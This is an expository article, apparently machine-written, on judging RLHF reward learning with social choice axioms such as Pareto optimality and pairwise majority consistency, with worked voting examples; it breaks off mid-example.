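# Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency as tests of reward learning from human comparisons

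## How reward models are fitted to comparisons, and how voting rules are judged

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it produces. It is mainly used for large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Few people could write a formula for a good answer, but most can pick the better of two. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score, then trains the model to give answers that score highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places the method within "post-training", the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text.

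The people who make the choices often disagree, and the score settles their disagreement much as an election does, so theorists can judge RLHF with the tools they use to judge elections. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proposed two such tests. Pareto optimality requires, roughly, that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow the majority on every pair of answers whenever some available scoring can do so. The paper proved that the standard method can fail both tests when the score is a linear function of an answer's features.

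### From comparisons to a trained model

Most later work follows the recipe for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. The company fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. The model then produced several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts in the training data, and a contractor ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of nine yields 36. Other developers show an annotator two responses and ask for the better one.

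Next comes the reward model, a function r that gives each response a number. (Strictly, it scores a prompt and response together.) In the usual design, Lambert explains, developers take a language model and add a linear layer that reads the model's internal representation of the last token and outputs a single number. They fit this function under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers response a to response b with probability

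1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

If a and b have equal rewards, the probability that a person picks a is one half, and it approaches 1 as the gap r(a) − r(b) grows. The gap is the logarithm of the odds of that choice. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the OpenAI team could shift its rewards until the example answers written by the contractors had an average reward of zero.

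Fitting means maximum likelihood, that is, choosing the rewards under which the observed choices were most probable. Taking the negative logarithm of the probability turns this into a penalty, the logistic loss. Each comparison with winner w and loser l costs

ln(1 + exp(r(l) − r(w))),

and the developer looks for the reward function with the smallest total. Methods of this shape, which add up a penalty for every disagreement with a comparison, are loss-based rules.

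Suppose three people compare a with b, and two of them prefer a. Write g for the gap r(a) − r(b). The total loss is

2 ln(1 + exp(−g)) + ln(1 + exp(g)),

and its slope in g is (exp(g) − 2) / (1 + exp(g)). The slope is zero when exp(g) = 2, so the best gap is ln 2, about 0.69. There the model predicts that a wins two times in three, exactly the share in the data. The total loss is 1.91 at that gap, against 2.08 if the two responses score the same and 2.38 if the gap is 2: overconfidence costs more here than indifference. Had all three people preferred a, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened and would never reach a minimum. In practice the reward model cannot choose each gap separately either. One set of parameters scores every response, and the fit has to compromise across all the comparisons at once.

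The last step trains the language model, called the policy, to produce responses with high reward. The algorithm also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and a policy optimised too strongly against it tends to exploit its errors. In the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write the objective as the average reward minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the old one. If training reaches the optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(β r), where r is its reward.

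Under this formula, a small reward gap can have a large effect on the policy. A gap of ln 2, which corresponds to a two-to-one split of opinion in favour of a, means that training multiplies the odds of a against b by 2^β. At β = 1 the odds double. At β = 5 they rise 32-fold, and a policy that began by giving the two responses equally often now gives a about 97% of the time when it gives either.

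Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method, trains the language model directly on the comparisons and aims at the same optimum. The question of how it combines conflicting choices still applies.

### Voting rules on one example

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. Its basic object is the voting rule, which takes a profile (everybody's rankings of the candidates) and returns a winner or a collective ranking. Different reasonable rules can return different rankings from the same votes. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a compact case with 23 voters and three candidates:

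| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | a | a | b | c | c |
| Second choice | b | c | c | a | b |
| Third choice | c | b | a | b | a |

Majorities prefer a to b by 12 votes to 11, b to c by 13 to 10, and c to a by 15 to 8. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied such votes. Every voter has a consistent ranking, but no ranking of the three candidates can agree with all three majorities.

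The Borda rule ranks candidates by their average share of the pairwise votes. Candidate c wins 15 of 23 votes against a and 10 of 23 against b, an average of 54%. Candidate b averages 52% and candidate a averages 43%, so the Borda ranking is c, b, a. Giving each voter's first choice two points and second choice one point produces the same order, with totals of 25, 24 and 20.

The Copeland rule counts how many opponents each candidate beats by majority, regardless of the margin. Here each candidate beats exactly one, so all three tie.

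The Kemeny ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise preferences. With 23 voters and three pairs of candidates, there are 69 preferences. The ranking b, c, a contradicts 30 of them, fewer than any other, so Kemeny puts b first. The Borda ranking contradicts 33. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places, puts a first, so each candidate comes first under some well-known rule.

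The cycle would disappear if just one of the four voters who rank c, a, b swapped their last two choices, because b would then beat a by 12 to 11. Copeland and Kemeny would both rank b, c, a, matching the majority on every pair. Borda would tie b and c at 25 points.

Theorists cannot check a voting rule against a known correct collective ranking, so they state properties that a good rule ought to have, called axioms, and prove which rules have them. Kenneth Arrow made this approach prominent in the 1950s with an impossibility theorem. He required a rule to work for any set of individual rankings, to return a complete and consistent collective ranking, to respect unanimous preferences, and to order any two candidates using only the voters' preferences between those two. With three or more candidates, only a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail, meets all four.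 Most theorists have responded by dropping the last requirement. The Borda rule violates it in the example, where 13 of 23 voters prefer b to c, but c finishes ahead because it does so well against a.

In RLHF, the annotators are the voters, the responses are the candidates, and the method that fits the reward model is the voting rule. Sorting responses from highest to lowest reward gives the collective ranking. A language model can also supply the votes. In Constitutional AI, a technique from Anthropic, a language model compares two responses using written principles, and its choices are used to fit the reward model just as an annotator's would be. Each principle then acts as a source of comparisons, and principles can conflict, as annotators' preferences can.

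Voting theory does not map perfectly onto reward learning. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates and usually assumes that every voter ranks all of them, whereas an annotator sees only a handful of the unlimited possible responses. An election also needs only to pick a winner, while a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. It can do that only because developers restrict it to some class of functions, its reward class. This restriction rules out some rankings altogether, which has no counterpart in an ordinary election, and it causes much of the trouble with the axioms.

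### Error or difference of opinion

Whether axioms are the right test depends partly on why annotators disagree. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, describe two old views of voting. In the first, some candidates really are better than others, and votes are noisy estimates of that quality. In the second, voters want different things, and the vote is meant to find a compromise.

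The noise view, which Condorcet worked out in 1785, assumes that a true ranking exists and that each voter orders each pair correctly, independently of the rest, with some fixed probability p above one half. In the 23-voter example, if the true ranking contradicts d of the 69 preferences, the observed votes have probability p^(69−d) × (1−p)^d. This probability rises as d falls, so the most likely true ranking is Kemeny's. The economist Peyton Young established this result for any number of candidates two centuries after Condorcet. If p is 0.6, the votes are about 3.4 times as probable under b, c, a as under the Borda ranking. But according to *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012), Young also found that when voters are noisy enough, the Borda winner is the candidate most likely to be the best.

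Bradley–Terry fitting belongs to the same family. It assumes that every response has a true reward and that people misjudge a pair more often when the two rewards are closer. If the comparisons arose this way, maximum likelihood is a sensible way to recover the rewards, and the two-to-one split above means that a is better and that people get this pair wrong a third of the time. More annotators would help, since their errors would cancel out.

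Now suppose that two thirds of people want a short answer and one third want a long one. The counts are the same and the fitted gap is still ln 2, but there is no error to remove and no true reward to find. More annotators would only measure the split more precisely. The fitting method is now a way of deciding between groups, and Ge and colleagues argue that axioms are appropriate here because questions of AI alignment involve "legitimate differences of opinion rooted in different values or priorities."

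One comparison per person cannot distinguish the two situations, so the evidence has to come from studying annotators more closely. OpenAI's trained contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high. They also wrote that their procedure aligned the model with "a specific group of people" rather than with human values at large. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had already reported significant disagreement between labelers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent.

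Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements in two datasets where at least three people had judged each pair of responses. After the researchers set aside cases where everyone's preference was slight, annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples by hand and traced most of the divergence to matters such as length, formatting and vague prompts. Mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in 14% of the sampled cases from one dataset and 24% from the other. The samples were small and the coders agreed with each other only moderately, so the exact shares deserve little weight, but they would have to be very far off for carelessness to explain most of the disagreement.

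Developers nonetheless often follow the noise view, replacing several annotators' choices with the majority's before fitting a model. For the pair above, this turns a two-to-one vote into a single vote for a, and the best-fitting gap rises from 0.69 to infinity. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels predict a decisive winner even where annotators split, and that training on every individual choice did not fix this. Researchers also continue to work on filtering out bad labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from very little to nearly 50%. With two options, an evenly divided public would give the same 50% as coin tosses, so the top of that range is weak evidence of error.

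Proponents of the opposite view sometimes overstate their case too. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) treats variation between annotators as an expression of plural human values, but acknowledges that it is still hard in practice to distinguish from mistakes. Knowing who the annotators were would help, but the same paper cites an analysis which found that the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting this after 2022.

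A third possibility, awkward for both camps, is that many votes may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research showing that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot. In two datasets of human feedback, removing the annotators with the most inconsistent judgements reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses is often easier than rating harm. But voting rules treat every vote as a preference, and if many votes are not, no axiom can correct for this.

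## The two axioms: what they require and whether to require it

Suppose five annotators rank three responses to the same prompt:

| Number of voters | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | a | b |
| Second choice | b | c |
| Third choice | c | a |

All five prefer b to c. Three of the five prefer a to b, and the same three prefer a to c. The profile is small enough to check each axiom by hand.

### What the definitions require

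Let w(a, b) be the share of voters who prefer a to b. Ge and colleagues say a rule satisfies Pareto optimality (PO) if it ranks a above b in every profile where w(a, b) = 1. In the example, PO therefore requires b to have a higher reward than c, but does not specify by how much. Three of the six possible rankings meet this requirement: a, b, c; b, a, c; and b, c, a.

Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) goes further. For every pair, a PMC ranking places a above b exactly when w(a, b) is greater than one half. A rule satisfies PMC if it returns the PMC ranking whenever the profile has a feasible one, meaning that some reward function in the reward class produces it without ties. The PMC ranking here is a, b, c.

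The Borda rule instead ranks the candidates b, a, c. Candidate a wins 60% of the votes against each opponent. Candidate b wins 40% against a and 100% against c, an average of 70%, and c averages 20%. The Borda ranking respects the unanimous preference for b over c but contradicts the majority preference for a over b, so Borda can violate PMC even when every ranking is available. In that setting it always satisfies PO, because if every voter places b above c, then every voter also places b above everything they place below c, which gives b the higher Borda score. The Copeland rule returns a, b, c, because a beats two opponents, b beats one and c beats none.

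A rule fails either axiom if it violates that axiom on even one profile, however rare that profile may be in practice. A theorem that a method "fails PO" therefore does not show how often violations occur.

A profile has at most one PMC ranking, because the majority fixes the order of every pair. A PMC ranking always satisfies PO, since a unanimous preference is a majority preference.

Many profiles have no PMC ranking, and then PMC places no requirement on the rule. This happens when majorities cycle, as in the 23-voter example. It also happens when voters split evenly on a pair, because a ranking has to put one of the two higher and neither has a majority.

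For this reason a rule can satisfy PMC and still violate PO. Suppose three voters rank four candidates, from best to worst, as abcd, bcda and cdab. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, so PMC does not apply. But all three voters prefer c to d, so a rule that ranks d above c here violates PO.

### Pareto optimality and Pareto efficiency

Economists usually apply "Pareto" to outcomes. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. In the five-voter profile, a and b are efficient and c is not, because everyone prefers b to c. The ranking b, c, a satisfies PO even though it puts the inefficient c above the efficient a, because PO requires only that c rank below b.

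A second difference matters for language models, which can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose one annotator gets a satisfaction of 1 from response a, 0 from b and 0.4 from c, and another gets 0 from a, 1 from b and 0.4 from c. PO compares single responses, and neither a nor b is unanimously better than c, so a reward model can rank c first without violating PO. But a model that gave a and b half the time each would give both annotators an average satisfaction of 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it always gave c, so c is inefficient in expected utility.

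A higher reward also doesn't guarantee that the trained model gives the better response more often than the worse one. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, write that a unanimously preferred response should receive a higher reward "and thus be more likely to be generated by the model." Training multiplies the odds of a against b by exp(β × gap), so a higher reward for a does raise its odds. But if the starting model gave b a thousand times as often as a, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 5 multiplies the odds by only 1.65, and the trained model still gives b about 600 times as often.

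### Relatives of pairwise majority consistency

Several other conditions resemble PMC, and papers on reward learning use them alongside it.

| Condition | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Every voter prefers a to b | a ranks above b |
| Pairwise majority consistency | One feasible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair | The rule returns that ranking |
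| Condorcet consistency | One candidate beats every other by majority | That candidate ranks first |
| Majority consistency | More than half of the voters put the same candidate first | That candidate ranks first |
| Winner monotonicity | a ranks first, and then a voter moves a up | a still ranks first |
| Separability | Two groups of voters give the same collective ranking | The merged group gives that ranking too |

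*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes Condorcet consistency as a weaker version of PMC and majority consistency as weaker still. Condorcet consistency does imply majority consistency, because a candidate that most voters put first beats every rival. But the claim that Condorcet consistency is weaker than PMC needs qualifying, because it fixes only the top place but applies to more profiles. For example, if three voters submit the rankings x, w, y, z; y, w, z, x; and z, w, x, y, then w beats each of the others by two votes to one, so Condorcet consistency puts w first. PMC does not apply, because x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Majority consistency does not apply either, because each voter puts a different candidate first.

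Neither PMC nor Condorcet consistency implies the other. Nasipuri and colleagues confirm that PMC does not imply Condorcet consistency. Their first method always satisfies PO and PMC but need not satisfy Condorcet consistency, because it drops every majority constraint if there is a cycle anywhere.

Winner monotonicity and separability compare what a rule does on different profiles, so they can't be checked from the ranking in a single election. Copeland fails separability, as Ge and colleagues show with two groups of voters ranking the same seven candidates. Copeland gives both groups the same ranking, with a first and b second. When the groups merge, b beats six opponents and a beats five, so b moves into first place.

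Dai and Fleisig doubt that all these conditions belong in reward learning. They argue that majority consistency has no clear translation, because a reward model has to score every response, not just pick a winner. This argument seems hasty, since a strongly optimised policy does mostly give the top-scoring response. But their doubt is a good reason not to count how many axioms a method passes as if they all mattered equally.

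### How published definitions differ

Ge and colleagues require a rule to match the majority ranking only if some reward function in the allowed class can induce it. Hollender and Kraiczy omit this condition: whenever a majority ordering exists, the rule must return a reward function that induces it. That can be impossible when the reward class is restricted. Ge and colleagues give a case with three voters and seven candidates in which the majority ranking puts one candidate on top, but no linear reward function can. Under the stricter wording, every linear rule fails on that profile. The PMC violation that Hollender and Kraiczy prove for polynomial reward functions holds under either wording, because the majority ranking in their example is also the ranking of a voter with linear preferences.

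PO does not need the same exception in Ge and colleagues' setting because they assume that every voter's own ranking is feasible. A rule can therefore always satisfy PO by copying one voter's ranking, which respects every unanimous preference by definition. Without that assumption, there may be no feasible ranking that satisfies PO. For example, a linear reward model whose only feature is response length can rank three responses only from short to long or from long to short. If everyone likes the medium-length one best, the model cannot satisfy PO.

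Ge and colleagues also assume that each voter ranks all the candidates. Hollender and Kraiczy allow for incomplete data by giving each voter a set of observed comparisons. They apply PO to the comparisons that appear in every voter's set, and count a majority as more than half of all voters. If 40 annotators each judge different pairs, any reward model satisfies both axioms, because no comparison appears in all 40 sets and no pair gets more than 20 votes. These definitions constrain the reward model only when the same voters judge the same pairs, or when someone infers the missing judgements. Ge and colleagues suggest inferring them by sampling, or by fitting a separate reward function to each voter.

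Nasipuri and colleagues state both axioms as conditions on a reward function r for a given profile. PO holds if r(a) > r(b) for every unanimous pair, and PMC holds if the majorities have no cycle and r(a) > r(b) for every majority pair. A developer can therefore count the pairs on which a single fitted reward model violates each axiom. Read literally, the definition makes every reward function fail PMC when there is a cycle. The intended condition must be that if there is no cycle, then r(a) > r(b) for every majority pair, because the paper's next sentence calls the axiom vacuous when there is a cycle, and its first method is consistent with that. Their version of PMC also covers some profiles with tied votes. If a and b tie and both beat c, then c must have the lowest reward. Under the definition of Ge and colleagues, the tie means that no PMC ranking exists, so a rule may put c anywhere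 that PO allows.

Dai and Fleisig depart furthest. They want axioms that cover responses nobody has compared and that ignore tiny preferences, so they set a margin ε. In their version of unanimity, if every voter's own reward for a exceeds that for b by more than ε, then the learned reward must do so too. Their version of Condorcet consistency applies the same margin to the average reward across voters. They present this as capturing majority preference, but the average can favor the response that most voters like less. Suppose two voters give a a reward 1 higher than b, and a third gives it a reward 3 lower. The majority prefers a, but the average gap is −1/3, so if ε is below 1/3, their condition requires b to score higher, which is the opposite of what PMC requires.

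### The case for Pareto optimality

The argument for PO is that a collective ranking should rest only on the voters' preferences. If everyone prefers a to b, no voter's preference counts in favour of b, so nothing justifies ranking b higher. Ge and colleagues call PO a basic requirement and note that every standard voting method satisfies it when all rankings are available. It is also a weak requirement, since a rule that copied one annotator's ranking and ignored everybody else would satisfy it.

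One objection to requiring PO is that real annotators are almost never unanimous, so it would hardly ever constrain anything. If each of 40 annotators independently chooses a with probability 0.9, all 40 choose it about 1.5% of the time. Unanimity in a small group is also weak evidence that the whole population agrees. Ten annotators from the same population would all choose a 35% of the time, although one person in ten disagrees.

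Hollender and Kraiczy accept that unanimity becomes unlikely with many raters, so they treat the criteria for judging responses as the voters instead. Anthropic has asked annotators to judge responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and each of these can count as one voter, as can each written principle in Constitutional AI. With three voters, unanimity is common. Even if independent coin tosses decided each criterion's preference, all three would agree on a quarter of pairs. A reward model that violates PO in this setting gives a higher reward to a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful, and it is hard to imagine a developer who wants that.

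Conitzer and colleagues cite precedents for the idea in philosophy of science, where some treat theoretical virtues as voters that rank rival theories, and in multi-criteria decision-making, where the voters are the factors relevant to a choice.

When the voters are principles, the justification for PO changes from respect for people's wishes to the idea that an option that is better in every relevant way is better overall. The list of principles therefore has to include everything relevant. If it contains helpfulness and honesty but not privacy, a response that reveals a stranger's address can win on both listed principles and still be the worse response. A developer can add the missing principle, but testing for PO won't show that it is missing.

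### Agreeing for the wrong reasons

The more serious objection comes from economics and philosophy. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2016) argued that unanimous preference is not enough to bind a society. His premise is that whoever makes the collective judgement needs a reason for it, and he held that a bare preference is not one. Someone who prefers to go on smoking may be better off stopping, and someone's taste for books does not by itself justify spending more on libraries. He also held that the collective judgement should draw only on the individuals, so it has to draw on their reasons as well as their preferences. If people share a preference for different reasons, Mongin calls the unanimity spurious and gives it no weight. He assumed throughout that the people were rational and could explain themselves, so the problem comes from how their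 reasons differ.

The clearest cases involve uncertainty. Suppose two annotators compare response a, which recommends voting for a ballot measure, with response b, which stays neutral. One annotator wants higher school spending and is 80% sure that the measure will raise it. The other wants lower spending and is 80% sure that the measure will cut it. Each assigns a value of 1 to the result they want, −2 to the opposite result and 0 to neutrality. Each expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from the recommendation and prefers a. If both thought the two results equally likely, each would expect −0.5 and prefer b. No shared probability makes them both prefer a, because the first annotator prefers it only if the probability of higher spending is above two thirds, and the second only if it is below one third.

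Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler turned this into a test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013). A unanimous preference counts only if some shared belief could justify everybody's preference, and the preference for a fails. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example in which supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds rule, because each side believes it has more than two thirds of the voters.

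Economists have known since 1979 that the Pareto principle, which requires society to respect every unanimous preference, can lead to dictatorship. As *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts, this happens when people maximise expected utility but hold different beliefs, and society must maximise expected utility too. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001) proposed limiting the principle to choices that involve only beliefs everyone shares. Society can then use weighted combinations of people's utilities and of their probabilities.

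Even this restriction misses some cases. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses people who agree on a probability only because each has different private information, and would all change their minds if they pooled it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who each hold a set of possible beliefs instead of one, and finds that unanimity can be spurious even when these sets are identical.

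The objection also applies to reward learning. Which of two medical or economic answers is better often depends on facts, and annotators can be wrong about them. If they all prefer the same answer, whether because of different mistakes or a shared one, PO requires the reward model to rank that answer higher. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler treat tastes differently because a taste cannot be mistaken. On that view, PO is safest for matters such as tone and format. Mongin would not go that far, because he thinks that tastes alone carry little weight.

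This does not justify a fitting method that violates PO. Bradley–Terry fitting never receives the annotators' reasons, so it is as likely to reverse a sound unanimous preference as a spurious one. Someone who takes Mongin seriously should collect reasons as well as choices. Conitzer and colleagues describe a way to do this, in which annotators justify each ranking by rating the responses against a fixed list of principles.

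If the voters are principles, Mongin's wording of the objection would make every agreement between helpfulness and harmlessness spurious, because they favour a response for different reasons by design. That can't be right, since an answer that is both more useful and safer is better for having both advantages. The narrower objection, about incompatible beliefs, fits this case better. It does not arise when one language model applies all the principles to the same text with the same information, though that model's errors may then affect every vote.

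### The case for following majorities

The argument for PMC is longer, and each step can be challenged. It assumes that voters count equally. If a and b were the only candidates, equal treatment would favour the one that more voters prefer. Adding other candidates should not change this result unless the majority preferences contradict one another. When a single ranking fits all the majority preferences, they do not contradict one another, so the rule should return that ranking if the reward model can produce it.

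A separate argument supports PMC if annotators are making errors about a true ranking. Under Condorcet's noise model, the most likely true ranking is the Kemeny ranking. The PMC ranking contradicts as few voters as possible on every pair, so whenever it exists it is the Kemeny ranking. This support depends on the error model. Young found that when voters are very noisy, the Borda winner is the most likely to be the best option, which favors Borda over PMC.

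Critics object that majority comparisons don't account for strength of preference. In the five-voter profile, PMC ranks a first although two of the five voters rank it last. Borda ranks b first, and no voter ranks b last. Defenders of Borda argue that a response everyone finds acceptable is a better compromise than one that 60% love and 40% hate, especially when a single model has to serve them all. If the three voters who prefer a to b do so only slightly, while the other two strongly dislike a, total satisfaction may be much higher with b.

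But rankings do not contain that information. The two voters who rank b, c, a may detest a, or they may barely distinguish it from c. Borda treats the number of candidates between b and a as a measure of intensity, but that number depends on which candidates are on the list. If c is removed, a beats b by three votes to two under Borda as well. So b leads only because c is on the list, even though all five voters rank c below b.

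In reward learning, the model produces the candidates, which often include near copies. Conitzer and colleagues note that Borda "badly violates" independence of clones, the requirement that adding a near-duplicate should not change which of the other candidates wins. By Arrow's theorem, no acceptable rule can always rank two candidates without regard to the others. Under PMC, the others can affect that ranking only in profiles where the majorities cycle or tie, or where the reward class cannot produce the majority ranking. I would therefore not treat the compromise argument as decisive without a direct measure of how strongly annotators feel.

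The other complaint is that PMC lets a bare majority decide everything. If 51 of 100 voters share one ranking, that is the PMC ranking, and the rule must return it. The other 49 lose on every pair of responses where they disagree with it, including the pairs they care about most.

Part of the answer is that PMC fixes the order of the rewards but not their size. If the vote splits 51–49 for a over b, a reward model can match that split by putting a above b by ln(51/49), or 0.04. At β = 5, this gap multiplies the odds of a against b by only 1.22, so a policy that initially gave each response half the time would still give b 45% of the time. The minority's preferred response nearly disappears only if the gap or the optimisation pressure is large. PMC does not guarantee minorities a share of the output, so developers who want that guarantee need a different kind of standard.

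Treating principles as voters helps the case for PO but weakens the case for PMC. Suppose a user asks how to make a dangerous pathogen. Accurate instructions are more helpful than a refusal and, if the refusal is evasive, arguably more honest. Helpfulness and honesty then outvote harmlessness, and PMC would require the instructions to score higher. People have a claim to equal weight that principles lack. A developer could give harmlessness more weight than the other two together, but the developer would then have decided the majority in advance.

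### How often majorities cycle

PMC applies only when majorities do not cycle, so its practical importance depends on how common cycles are. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) studied this for language models in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They first proved that, if there are no ties, some reward function agrees with every majority exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. The result covers all reward functions, so a richer model cannot get around it.

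They then estimated how likely a cycle is. With three responses there are six possible rankings, and a simulation over all the ways to divide a population among the six found that about 6% of the divisions produce a cycle. For more responses they assumed "impartial culture", under which each labeler independently draws a ranking and all rankings are equally likely. With n responses and at least three labelers, the probability of a cycle is at least

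1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The quantity that grows is the number of responses that the same labelers rank. The number of labelers can stay at three.

A short calculation shows why the bound has this shape. Three labelers ranking three responses can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and 12 of them, or one in 18, are cyclic. If n responses are divided into separate groups of three, the groups are independent under impartial culture, so the chance that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). With nine responses, the most that OpenAI's contractors ranked at a time for InstructGPT, the probability of a cycle is at least about 16%. This lower bound rises to about 44% with 30 responses and 85% with 99. The true probabilities are higher because cycles can also run across groups.

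Impartial culture is an extreme assumption because it implies that two annotators agree on a pair only half the time, whereas OpenAI's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore proved a second version, under a model in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, the same bound holds, but its constants now depend on those two numbers and on the number of labelers.

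Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences with high probability, but the second theorem supports a narrower claim, because its cycles come from asking only a few people. The theorem assumes that a labeler prefers response i to response j with probability equal to i's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with each weight equal to exp(r). A whole population that behaved this way would have no cycle, since the majority would always favour the response with the larger weight. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, adding labelers makes the cycles disappear. Real populations can also have cycles, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence of them, but the theorem does not measure how often they occur.

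Common practice also keeps n small. A developer who shows annotators only two responses to a prompt cannot observe a cycle for that prompt. The theorem matters when many responses to one prompt need scores, and a reward model provides such scores during training.

A single cycle among any three responses makes PMC inapplicable to the whole set. Condorcet consistency remains applicable more often as the number of responses, n, grows. Under the same assumptions, Liu and colleagues show that the probability that one response beats all the others falls roughly as 1/√n with three labelers, and close to 1/n with a large odd number of them, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both rates are much slower than the exponential rate at which the probability of a cycle-free profile falls.

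Nasipuri and colleagues also offer a variant of their first method that keeps most of the majority constraints. When majorities cycle, the variant removes enough majority pairs to break every cycle, but never a unanimous pair, and enforces the rest. A response that beats every other response by majority cannot be part of a cycle, so the variant always ranks it first.

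## Bradley–Terry fitting when every response has its own reward

The simplest case to analyse puts no restriction on the reward function. Every voter judges every pair from a fixed list of candidate responses to one prompt, and the developer may give each candidate any reward, independently of the rest. This case shows how the Bradley–Terry loss handles disagreement without the complications of a restricted reward class. The fitted rewards rank the candidates by Borda score, so the rule satisfies PO but fails PMC. Nobody builds a reward model this way, since it could not score new responses, and Ge and colleagues consider the rule arguably impractical for RLHF.

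### Why the rewards follow the Borda score

As before, w(a, b) is the share of voters who prefer a to b. Write σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so that σ(r(a) − r(b)) is the share the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The average loss per voter on this pair is

w(a, b) ln(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))) + w(b, a) ln(1 + exp(r(a) − r(b))).

Its slope in r(a) simplifies to σ(r(a) − r(b)) − w(a, b), the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum of the total loss, the slopes from all of a's pairs must add up to zero, so

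sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of w(a, b).

The model can be wrong about any single pair, but it must get each candidate's total right.

To turn totals into a ranking, let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over every candidate c. When t = r(a), this sum includes a's comparison with itself, which contributes σ(0) = 1/2. The condition above then becomes

f(r(a)) = 1/2 + sum over b of w(a, b).

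The function f is the same for every candidate and always increases with t, so one candidate has a higher reward than another exactly when its total share of votes is larger. Dividing this total by the number of opponents gives the Borda score, which completes the proof.

In the 23-voter example, the fitted rewards are about 0.12 for c, 0.06 for b and −0.17 for a, which matches the Borda order c, b, a.

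Most of this proof is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the condition on totals to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford in 1957. All four assumed that the votes came from a Bradley–Terry model. In that case, the Borda ranking cannot conflict with the majority, because a majority prefers a to b exactly when r(a) is higher than r(b). Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, stated the result in nearly the form given here, which does not need that assumption. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in 2023.

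### Unanimous pairs and majority pairs

Borda respects every unanimous preference when voters rank all the candidates, so unrestricted Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies PO. The proof also gives a minimum size for the reward gap. If everyone prefers a to b, then a takes all the votes in their direct contest and does at least as well as b against every other candidate, so its total exceeds b's by at least 1. With n candidates, f can rise by at most n/4 per unit of reward, because the slope of σ is at most 1/4, so the reward gap is at least 4/n. With nine candidates that is 0.44, which multiplies the odds of a against b by at least 9 at β = 5. With 100 candidates, the guaranteed gap is 0.04 and the odds may rise by only about a fifth.

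PMC fails in an example with just five voters. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, imagine asking five people about their favourite colour:

| Number of voters | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | red | blue |
| Second choice | green | red |
| Third choice | blue | green |

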